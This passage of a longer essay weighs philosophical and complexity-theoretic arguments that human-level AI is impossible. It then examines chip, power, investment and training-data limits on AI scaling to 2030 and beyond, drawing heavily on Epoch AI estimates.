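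The argument depends on the third step, which *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) calls problematic. A person can see only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and a computer can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person also has to know that the system is consistent. That may be easy for a small textbook system, but here the system would have to capture everything a human mind can prove. People make mistakes with far shorter systems. Gottlob Frege spent years on a set of axioms for arithmetic, then learned from a 1902 letter from Bertrand Russell that they were inconsistent.

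The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. Nobody would conclude from this that everyone else is more intelligent than he is.

Even if the argument were sound, it would not be enough to show that human-level AI is impossible. The equivalence premise requires a machine to match an average adult, and most adults have never heard of a Gödel sentence. Simon points out that dealing with the everyday world might require only abilities that a computer can have, even if mathematical insight requires more.

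Penrose thinks that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that an artificial system need not be an ordinary computer, or a computer at all. Penrose accepts that the brain is a physical mechanism, so engineers might build a device that uses the same processes.

That reply saves the premise, but it implies that human-level AI would be harder to build. Today's AI runs on digital computers, so if Penrose were right, neither larger models nor better training would be enough. Engineers would first have to identify the quantum process and then learn to build with it, and nobody can say whether that would take less than three centuries. More importantly, Gödel's theorem gives us no good reason to believe such a process exists.

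### Are people more than Turing machines?

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher who contributed to the 2012 symposium, based his argument on the theory of computation. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical description of a computer, has fixed rules and unlimited memory, but there are problems it cannot solve. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever.

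Bringsjord mainly argued that a machine at the Turing level can never create one above it, so ordinary AI can never lead to superintelligence. He also argued that people are above the Turing level and AI is confined to it, so AI can never reach human level. Only this secondary argument challenges the equivalence premise.

Chalmers found no argument in Bringsjord's commentary for placing people above the Turing level, and he thinks the Gödelian arguments Bringsjord has used elsewhere fail. He added that if people were above that level, some natural process would have to be responsible, and an artificial system might use that process too. He also pointed out that a machine's computational class is a poor guide to its intelligence, since mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein could all be at the Turing level.

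What people can do doesn't suggest that they exceed the limits of computation. Suppose a program searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stops if it finds one. Whether it ever stops is a single case of the halting problem, and people needed 167 years and a machine's help to find out that it never does.

### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus argued that a machine that works by following rules could never have ordinary human know-how. A good driver doesn't consult a list of instructions before braking, and a chess master often just sees the right move. Written instructions for these skills would also require instructions about when to apply them, and so on without end.

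Dreyfus's argument rests on the questionable assumption that a machine has to follow rules about its subject. Most AI programs did in 1972, but a neural network follows rules for multiplying and adding numbers, and nobody writes it any rules about braking or chess. As Chalmers notes, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanism of roughly this sort. His argument is therefore evidence against direct programming as a route to human-level AI, which Chalmers also doubted, and the decline of hand-coded AI suggests that Dreyfus was largely right about it.

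Dreyfus also thought that human skill depends on having a body and living among other people. In the 2012 symposium, Francis Heylighen stressed the body and Chris Nunn stressed culture. Chalmers answered that if these are essential, engineers can supply them by putting the AI in a robot surrounded by other intelligent systems, or by simulating a body and its surroundings.

### If part of the mind is not physical

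Dualism makes human-level AI impossible only if a non-physical part of the mind affects what people do and nobody can reproduce its effects. Chalmers sees little evidence for such a mind, but he leaves the objection open because we know so little about the brain and consciousness.

To show that human-level AI is impossible, a dualist has to rule out two ways of reproducing a non-physical mind's effects. First, if such a mind influenced behaviour in a regular way, engineers could try to copy the regularities without copying their source. Second, a child's mind appears when a physical body develops in the right way, so perhaps one would appear in an artificial body that was similar enough.

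In 1637 René Descartes, the most famous dualist, wrote that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. Language models now do this well enough that one of them, GPT-4.5, has passed for human. A dualist can point instead to abilities that machines still lack, but each time machines gain another one, there is less reason to think that the mind needs a non-physical part to explain what it does.

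### Landgrebe and Smith: a physical brain that nobody can model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach the same conclusion as the dualist without the dualism. They call their position a version of strict materialism and accept that the brain is a physical system. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) and a paper of October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith argue roughly as follows:

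1. Human intelligence is the work of a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings.
2. People cannot model such a system well enough to reproduce its behaviour.
3. A computer can only run mathematical models.
4. So no computer will ever have human-level intelligence.

"Complex" is a technical term here. The book lists seven properties of a complex system, including shifting boundaries, a continual supply of energy from outside, and chaos, in which tiny differences grow into large ones. The 2026 paper relies mostly on another of the seven, the lack of ergodicity.

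A process is ergodic if the average over time in one long history equals the average across all possible histories at one moment. For a quantity X, this means that

(1/T) × (the sum of X over a time T) → E[X] as T grows

where E[X] is the average across histories. Dice are ergodic in this sense. One die rolled 6,000 times averages about 3.5, and so do 6,000 dice rolled once each. Now suppose someone picks a coin from a bag in which half the coins have two heads and half have two tails, and then keeps tossing it. Across many such people, half the tosses are heads, but each person sees only heads or only tails. That process is non-ergodic.

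Landgrebe and Smith borrow a less obvious example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor across players is

(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But over time a typical player gets about as many of one factor as of the other, and the two together multiply wealth by 0.9. The typical factor per round is therefore

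√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5%. If everyone starts with £100, the four equally likely results after two rounds are £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average has risen to £110.25, though three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is about £13,150 and the typical player has 52p. A few enormous winners account for the difference.

Ergodicity matters for AI because a model is trained to minimise its average error on a set of examples. That average reliably predicts future errors only if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith say that both human intelligence and the world it deals with are non-ergodic, so future cases will always come from a different distribution. If so, good results in training would not guarantee good results later, and nobody could ever collect an adequate sample of intelligent behaviour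 to train on.

### Where the argument goes too far

The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a model of it fits in one line, and the calculations above predict its results exactly. Its rule never changes, and a learner that recorded the factors instead of the players' wealth could work out the rule from a few hundred rounds. So a non-ergodic process can be easy to model, and it need not produce new kinds of cases in the future. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the example is simple and doesn't carry over to real complex systems. But then their argument rests on a separate claim, that the future differs from the past in ways no model can handle, and not on the definition of ergodicity.

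People also have only past evidence to prepare them for the future. A nurse trains on past cases, and nothing guarantees that next year's patients will resemble them. If a lack of guarantees made intelligent behaviour impossible, nurses couldn't behave intelligently either. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", an ability they call intelligence. This overstates what people can do. Adults have decades of preparation, and someone who has never driven will not cope well on a motorway.

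Simon presses this point by considering two meanings of "coping". If it means doing as well as someone with an accurate model of the world, people don't cope, because nobody can consistently beat the stock market or forecast the weather a month ahead. If it means something less demanding, a computer might also manage it without an accurate model. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the argument has this flaw as Simon states it, but deny that it is their argument. Their claim about the brain raises the same difficulty, however the premises are arranged.

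Engineers may not need a model of intelligence at all. Nobody wrote down equations for English before training a language model. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the trained network is itself a huge implicit model, and only a partial one. But a partial model may be enough. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argues that every model leaves things out and that people also act on incomplete knowledge. For instance, a self-driving car doesn't have to be provably safe to match human drivers, because they aren't provably safe either.

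A similar point applies to brain emulation. Landgrebe and Smith say that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only "one trajectory of a non-ergodic system", and so wouldn't predict an open environment. But every person is also one such trajectory, so a machine that reproduced an ordinary person's would be human-level AI in Chalmers's sense, however badly it predicted the environment.

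A stronger argument is that nobody could measure the state of every particle in a brain, but the cruder emulations that researchers are attempting don't need such measurements.

Rapaport separates the claim that no known mathematics can model complex systems from the claim that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second. In their book they compare it to the proof that no program can solve the halting problem, but they offer no comparable proof. Their evidence is that existing methods fail, that success would take a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and that eminent physicists thought such an advance impossible. This evidence may show that the problem is extremely hard, but it gives little idea of what people, or people helped by machines, will know in 2300.

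Their 2026 paper does predict that machines will fail on token sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, since no training text contained the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has fixed rules and isn't a complex system. That would be reasonable, but it would make the prediction much narrower, and the way to test it would be to give a machine several weeks of unfamiliar office work.

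### A theorem about learning from people

Defenders of neural networks sometimes appeal to a theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith correctly object that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that training won't find it in any realistic amount of time.

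They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like machine from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it, and n is the number of bits needed to describe the situation. She must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) is human-like] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set a person might show in situation s, so the fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The extra term ε(n) can be tiny, provided it doesn't shrink too fast as n grows. If 10 of 1,000 possible replies would be human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time and Dr Ingenia only has to do slightly better.

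The other assumptions are just as generous. Her data contain no errors or bias, she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented, and she knows that a suitable program exists. She doesn't have to succeed every time. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so they don't object to computers as such.

They conclude that her task is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows explosively with n. If a method needs 2^n steps, a situation of 100 bits, or about 12 characters of text, takes about 10^30 steps. A computer doing 10^18 steps a second would need 40,000 years. Faster machines would hardly help, because doubling the speed lets the method handle only one more bit in the same time. If the theorem applied to real AI, it would permanently rule out this route.

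The proof works by contradiction, using a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The puzzle is to say which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is intractable, given standard assumptions that most experts believe but nobody has proved. The rest is short:

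1. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for her task.
2. Give it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on new strings, and repeat the whole process several times.
4. If the best program beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Hirahara's result rules that out, so Dr Ingenia has no such method. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that gets an enormous number of situations wrong, however impressive it looks.

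### Guerzhoy's reply

The problem is in the second step, where the examples are no longer of human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof needs a method that works on any distribution a computer can sample from quickly. Some of those distributions are like well-encrypted messages, with a hidden rule that no learner could find. A method could fail on these and still learn how people behave, because human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players make legal moves, and letter writers mostly use real words.

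The proof shows that no fast method can learn everything that a fast program can compute. Computer scientists have known this, in outline, since the 1980s. Guerzhoy shows the proof's limits by replacing human behaviour with labelled photographs. The same proof then implies that learning to label the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, is intractable, though a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. It would even imply that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

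The argument would also apply to children. A child who learns to talk like her neighbours is learning human-like behaviour from examples. She succeeds partly because her brain favours some patterns over others from the start. Machine-learning researchers call such a preference an inductive bias, and their systems have one too. Guerzhoy argues that any real proof would have to show that no feasible inductive bias suits human behaviour.

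One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, so human behaviour contains the unlearnable cases after all. Guerzhoy answers that if the data include the written working, the task may become much easier, and if they leave out a secret key, failure is unsurprising. An ordinary person couldn't predict the output without the key either. A full repair would also need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has.

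Guerzhoy's reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds that if producing creatures with human-level language really is intractable, then either physical processes on Earth did it through an almost impossibly lucky accident or the standard assumptions about intractability are wrong. This argument is suggestive but not decisive, because the observation selection effect prevents us from ruling out such an accident, and because evolution didn't learn from examples of human behaviour, so its task wasn't exactly the same as Dr Ingenia's.

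The same paper finds a related weakness in an older argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. When something changes, a thinker has to work out which of its beliefs are affected, and this problem is intractable in general. But nobody has shown that people always solve it exactly, so a machine may not have to either.

None of this proves that machines can learn to behave like people, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim it does. Evidence from existing systems has to settle that question. The theorem sets a very low standard, which language models easily meet on text. Chinchilla typically assigned a probability of about 14% to the next token in human writing, while a blind guess among tens of thousands of tokens would be right less than 0.01% of the time.

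Results outside ordinary text are more disputed. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, researchers trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million decisions by 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They reported that it predicted human behaviour with up to 64% accuracy, but critics responded that it may have been memorising patterns. This objection matters more for explaining how people think, which is van Rooij and colleagues' main concern, than for the equivalence premise, which requires only that a machine do the work, whether or not it does so in a human way.

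### Three checks for any impossibility argument

New arguments that human-level AI is impossible appear regularly, and readers can find most of the faults described above by asking three questions. Does the argument also rule out something that exists, such as a human learner? If it is sound, does it rule out every way of building human-level AI, or just one? Has a machine already done something the argument implies no machine can do?

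| Argument | Does it prove too much? | Routes it would close | Does current performance contradict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel and computability (Lucas, Penrose, Bringsjord) | Yes, if a blind spot is enough to show a lack of intelligence, since people have them too | All that rely on digital computers | No, since it concerns abilities that ordinary work doesn't use |
| Rule-following (Dreyfus) | Yes, if obeying physical laws counts as following rules, since the brain does that | Direct programming | Only if it is meant to cover neural networks |
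| Dualism | No | All, if nobody can reproduce the mind's effects | Descartes's version, yes |
| Complex systems (Landgrebe and Smith) | Yes, since people also learn from a past that differs from the future | All that run on computers | In mathematics, yes |
| Intractable learning (van Rooij and colleagues) | Yes, since it would rule out image recognition | Learning from examples of human behaviour | Yes, for predicting text |

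A machine's success counts only against arguments that predicted it would fail. Gödel's theorem, for example, is compatible with a machine that proves the Riemann hypothesis, and a good chatbot is not evidence against a form of dualism that makes no predictions about behaviour.

Dualism does best on the first two checks but has the least evidence behind it. It would seriously threaten the premise only if someone found neurons firing in a way that their physical causes don't explain. Penrose's view would do so only if someone found a physical process in the brain that affects thought and that no computer can simulate. Even then, critics would have to show that engineers couldn't build a device that used the process.

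## Check the limits of chips, power, money and data

The scaling argument assumed that the computation available for training would keep growing, which requires chips, electricity, money and data. A shortage of any of these differs from an impossibility in principle, because people can often make more of what is scarce. A shortage that people can overcome by 2300 would only delay human-level AI.

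### The forecast for 2030

The standard forecast is *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI. The computation used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year and had reached about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Six more years at that rate would give 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as was used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI concluded that a run of that size would probably be feasible by 2030 if someone was willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

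To reach this conclusion, the researchers estimated how large a training run each resource would allow if the others were plentiful. They assumed that a run lasts two to nine months and that one company can get only part of the world's supply. They measured chips in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that does about 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Supply behind the estimate |
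|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 1 to 5 gigawatts |
| Power across linked sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2 to 45 gigawatts |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 20 to 400 million H100s or equivalent |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, including images and video |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | Delays inside the computer, with current designs |

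Power is likely to run short first, followed by chips. The data estimate is the least certain, since its high end is more than 3,000 times its low end.

So far the trend has held. In 2025 xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times the 2024 record, though companies now publish too little for outsiders to follow the largest runs closely. Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, again found no compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030. Most of the public figures on these limits come from Epoch AI, so an error in its methods would affect much of the evidence.

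### Power

The cluster that trained Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 needed 27 megawatts, about as much as 23,000 American homes. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected its chips to be four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to halve the power again, and the run to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

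EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the American electricity industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI, gives a range. By then the largest runs drew more than 100 megawatts. If computation grows 4.5-fold a year while chips become 40% more efficient and runs get 15% longer, the power needed grows each year by a factor of

4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15) ≈ 2.8

With some allowance for error in these trends, Epoch AI expects the largest runs to need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

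The United States has about 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity, so it could supply a 6-gigawatt run. Supplying that much power in one place would be harder, because the largest American power station produces only 6.8 gigawatts. Data centres already use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity, and EPRI thinks their share could reach 41% to 59% by 2030. For the whole country, Energy Central's *Powering Intelligence* reports an EPRI forecast of 9% to 17%, up from 4% or 5% now.

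Developers can get round a local power shortage by spreading a training run across several sites, as Google has done. They can also pay for new power plants. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, and the United States added 250 gigawatts of gas power between 2000 and 2010. Epoch AI estimates that even if developers paid for all the new plants, power would cost only about 40% as much as the chips in 2030. But a new plant waits about five years to join the American grid, and a transmission line takes about ten years to complete.

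These limits would delay human-level AI. An electricity shortage would prevent it only if every kind of human-level AI needed more power than people could ever generate. There is no sign of that, and a human brain runs on about 20 watts.

### Chips

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The computing power they sell each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, which means it doubles every nine months. Epoch AI found that growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold, when ChatGPT's success caused a rush to buy.

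Even the slower rate would be enough for the 2030 forecast. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs almost 20 million H100s, about a fifth of a world stock of 100 million. If the stock also grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in late 2027.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* names two main bottlenecks in 2025 other than the processors themselves: high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Manufacturers are expanding both. If processor production reached its limit, AI companies could outbid phone makers for the most advanced production lines. After that, they would need new factories, which take four or five years to build. A chip shortage would therefore be another delay, unless something destroyed the factories or kept people from replacing them. Most of the best factories are in Taiwan, so a war there is the obvious danger.

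### What export controls have done

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that their share had fallen over time. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one.

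China lags much less in models than in computing power. When computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a country with a seventh as much as the leader is about two years behind. But in June 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are mostly Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by only four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In cybersecurity the best of them, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. Catching up takes fewer resources because the leaders have already shown what works.

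It is hard to tell how much of the compute gap the controls caused, since American companies would have spent more anyway. The controls delay Chinese developers, but they mostly affect who builds human-level AI first and are barely an obstacle to the equivalence premise. If China's 10% of the world's compute disappeared, the rest of the world would replace it in about six weeks at the current rate of growth.

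### When one run needs every chip

The largest training run is growing faster than the supply of chips, and this can't last. Suppose a run uses 5% of the world's computing capacity, runs grow fourfold a year and capacity grows 2.5-fold. The share of capacity that the largest run needs after t years is

5% × (4 / 2.5)^t = 5% × 1.6^t

The share reaches 13% after two years, 33% after four and 100% after about six years and four months. The starting point matters little. *AI in 2030* puts the present share at 2.5%, and starting from that figure delays reaching 100% by a year and a half.

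In practice, training runs would hit the chip limit sooner, because no company owns all the chips or can use all of its own for one run. OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between serving customers and research, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* shows that experiments take most of the research half. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI assumed that one run could use at most about 26% of the world's chips. A run that starts at 5% reaches that limit in three and a half years.

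After that, either capacity has to grow faster or runs have to grow more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that spending on chips and data centres would have to more than double every year for capacity to grow fourfold a year. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If it were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled every year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

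If growth in runs slows to 2.5-fold a year, a hundredfold increase will take five years instead of three and a third. Better methods could partly compensate by getting more ability from the same computation. The slowdown hardly matters for a claim about 2300, but it matters a lot for forecasts of the 2030s, because if computation drives progress, the next few years should bring more progress than the same number of years later on.

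### The latency limit

More chips can do more work at once, but some steps in training have to wait for others. This puts a limit on the size of a run that money alone can't remove. It arises as follows:

1. A language model consists of layers, and each layer needs the previous one's output before it can start.
2. Training passes through every layer twice, once to make predictions and once to work out how to change the weights. Each pass through a layer involves four multiplications of large tables of numbers, one after another.
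3. Each multiplication takes at least 13.7 microseconds on the chips Epoch AI studied, mostly because the chips have to exchange results. Eight of them take about 110 microseconds, which Epoch AI rounds up to 120.
4. The model processes its training text in batches and updates its weights after each one, so the next batch has to wait. Larger batches mean fewer waits, but beyond a certain size they teach the model little more. Epoch AI assumed 60 million tokens.

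A model with 700 trillion weights and 20 training tokens per weight would need 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 230 million batches. To finish in nine months, the computer would have to process each batch in a tenth of a second, which is enough time for about 850 layers. Epoch AI thinks a model that size would need roughly that many layers, so this is the largest model that could be trained in time. Training it would take 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

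The true limit could be lower, because a large run has to send data between many servers, which can raise the delay to 400 microseconds a layer. The range in the table therefore starts at 3 × 10^30 FLOP. If runs reached 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 and kept growing fourfold a year, they would hit the limit between 2032 and 2034.

The latency limit is still distant, and engineers could push it back with faster connections or models that have fewer layers. They could also train for longer. With the same equipment and batch size, a ten-year run would allow almost 50 times as much computation as a nine-month run. No company would want to wait that long while its competitors' methods improved, but a civilisation with nearly three centuries to spare could, so latency would only cause a delay.

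### Money

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion, but only because suppliers delivered computing capacity late.

The companies' income has not kept up with their capital spending. In July, The Next Web (2026) reported an Epoch AI estimate that the largest cloud companies' capital spending was growing about 70% a year while their operating cash grew 23%, so spending would overtake cash around the third quarter. The results for that quarter suggest it has. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports that, after capital spending, Amazon was $33.5 billion short, Google's parent Alphabet $9.1 billion and Meta $2.1 billion, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. Together the four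 were about $26 billion short, though they define these terms slightly differently and a European fine accounted for $5.2 billion of Alphabet's outflow.

The companies can borrow or sell shares to cover the gap, and Alphabet had already raised $85 billion in equity, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Their cloud revenue is also growing. It rose 39% in a year at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google. But investors are less patient than they were, and Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% in a day after it published its results.

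Anthropic depends more heavily on future growth. In the third quarter it had $17 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss to expensive short-term computing contracts. The company has also committed to $895.4 billion of future purchases and leases, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

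Larger projects also take longer to build. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long a laboratory has to wait for computing power at each level of investment:

| Project | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power station | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
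| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI expected investors to wait for the returns on one project before paying for a much larger one. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. On the trend at the time, a laboratory would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing power around 2030. With the waits included, the date moved to about 2035.

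Anthropic's commitments are evidence against the claim about investors, since the company has promised to pay for years of expansion before anyone can know the returns. Its spending on computation is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling, while Epoch AI's trend assumed growth of 2.2 times a year. But these commitments don't speed up factory construction, and committing so early exposes a company to larger losses if revenue is lower than expected.

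### If investment fell

Suppose revenue falls short of expectations and spending on AI chips halves. A dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year, so after two years and eight months the smaller budget would buy as much new computing power as the old one did. If spending fell by 90%, this would take almost nine years. In the meantime, the chips already in data centres would keep working, and researchers could continue looking for better methods.

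This calculation is somewhat optimistic, because AI companies' spending is part of what makes chips improve, and a long slump could slow that improvement. *AI in 2030* cites an analysis that found room for at least a 50-fold improvement in AI hardware, or about 15 years of improvement at 30% a year. Even if a slump doubled the time chips take to improve, a 90% fall in spending would cause a delay of less than 20 years.

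A crash could therefore easily ruin a forecast for 2035, but it would only delay human-level AI, not defeat a claim about 2300. Lack of money would defeat that claim only if funders stayed away for most of three centuries, and by then the obstacle would be their loss of interest rather than a shortage of funds. Epoch AI points out that the world pays about $60 trillion a year in wages, so anyone who thought they could build a machine to do even a small part of that work would have a strong reason to try again.

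### Running out of text

In 2024 the largest known training sets contained about 15 trillion tokens, and they had been growing 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the public web contains about 500 trillion tokens without duplicates. The estimate could be as low as 100 trillion if it includes only existing collections, or as high as 3,000 trillion if it includes private text. If training sets kept growing 2.7-fold a year, they would reach 100 trillion tokens in 2026, 500 trillion around the end of 2027 and 3,000 trillion around the end of 2029.

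In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated more carefully that developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if they trained models on more text than is most efficient for their size. *AI in 2030* says this could plausibly happen before 2027. Results so far show little sign of a shortage, since the prediction error of OpenAI's models fell faster in 2026 than before.

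Text in some languages will run short sooner. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with almost half for English, and that large Chinese platforms such as WeChat don't share their data with outside developers. The Chinese government plans to build national training sets by 2028.

Data "runs out" when a model has been trained on all of it once. Training a model on the whole public web, with the model's size scaled in proportion to the data, would take about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, less than half of what Epoch AI expects to be feasible by 2030. Images and video could roughly triple the supply of data and allow training runs about ten times as large, but it is unclear how much this extra data would improve a model's reasoning.

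### When models learn from models

The other obvious source of text is AI itself, which can write as much as anyone wants. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. The models got steadily worse, and by the ninth generation a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

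When each new AI model learns from text written by the one before, rare words and facts disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of human text, and each new model learns from 1,000 words written by the previous model. The chance that the word doesn't appear in those 1,000 words is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the word is missing, the next model can't learn it or pass it on. More text slows the loss, but there are always rarer words and facts to lose, and each model also adds its own mistakes.

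This happened in the main experiment, where each generation's text replaced the original. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in every round, the models deteriorated much less. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the error stays bounded if developers add the new text to the old instead of replacing it. Developers can keep the human text that already exists, so model collapse doesn't prove that synthetic data can't work, though it is a reason to use it carefully.

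### Substitutes for human text

Checking a model's output helps even more than keeping the old text. If a model writes 100 programs and a test shows that three of them work, the test has added information the model didn't have about which programs work. Epoch AI estimates that high-quality synthetic data might take about as much computation to produce as to train on, which would double the total computation needed. At its current growth rate, the supply of chips would double in nine months, enough to cover the increase.

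AI models can produce enough data. OpenAI's were already writing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or 36 trillion a year. The weakness is in checking the data, because when a check is unreliable, more computation eventually stops improving the data. Learning from reward has the same difficulty with open-ended work.

In a practice environment, such as a simulated office computer with tasks to complete, the model generates its own data by attempting the tasks, so a small amount of human work can produce a lot of training data. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and solutions to generate trillions of tokens of practice as it learned to reason.

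Developers also pay experts to write new material, but experts can't write enough to replace the web. Ten thousand experts each writing 2,000 words a day would need more than 2,000 years to produce 15 trillion tokens. Their work is worth buying when a model can use it many times, as with a hard problem whose answer a program can check, or when it covers something nobody has written down. Much of what people know about their jobs has never been written down, and recording it for every occupation would be slow and expensive but not impossible.

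### What a child manages with

The words a child hears by age 13 would fill less than a hundred-thousandth of a 15-trillion-token training set. Human-level intelligence therefore does not require trillions of tokens of text.

A child also has her senses and a head start from evolution. That head start can't contain much data, though, because the human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte, while a training set of that size takes up about 45,000 gigabytes. Evolution instead supplied a very good way of learning, and engineers might take a long time to find one.

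The supply of text therefore limits one method, which compensates for inefficient learning by training on enormous amounts of text. Even if the substitutes for text fail and nobody finds a more efficient learner for a century, the shortage will delay human-level AI rather than prevent it.

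## Check for decisions and disasters that could stop development

Shortages of chips, power, money or data would probably only delay human-level AI. A decision not to build it, or a disaster that left nobody able to, could keep it from ever arriving, even if the equivalence premise is true. Chalmers thought decisions were more likely than disasters to prevent it, though he found it "far from obvious" that anything would get in the way. He also doubted that prevention would work indefinitely.

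He once discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. They generally agreed that the US government would not try to prevent human-level AI, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first.

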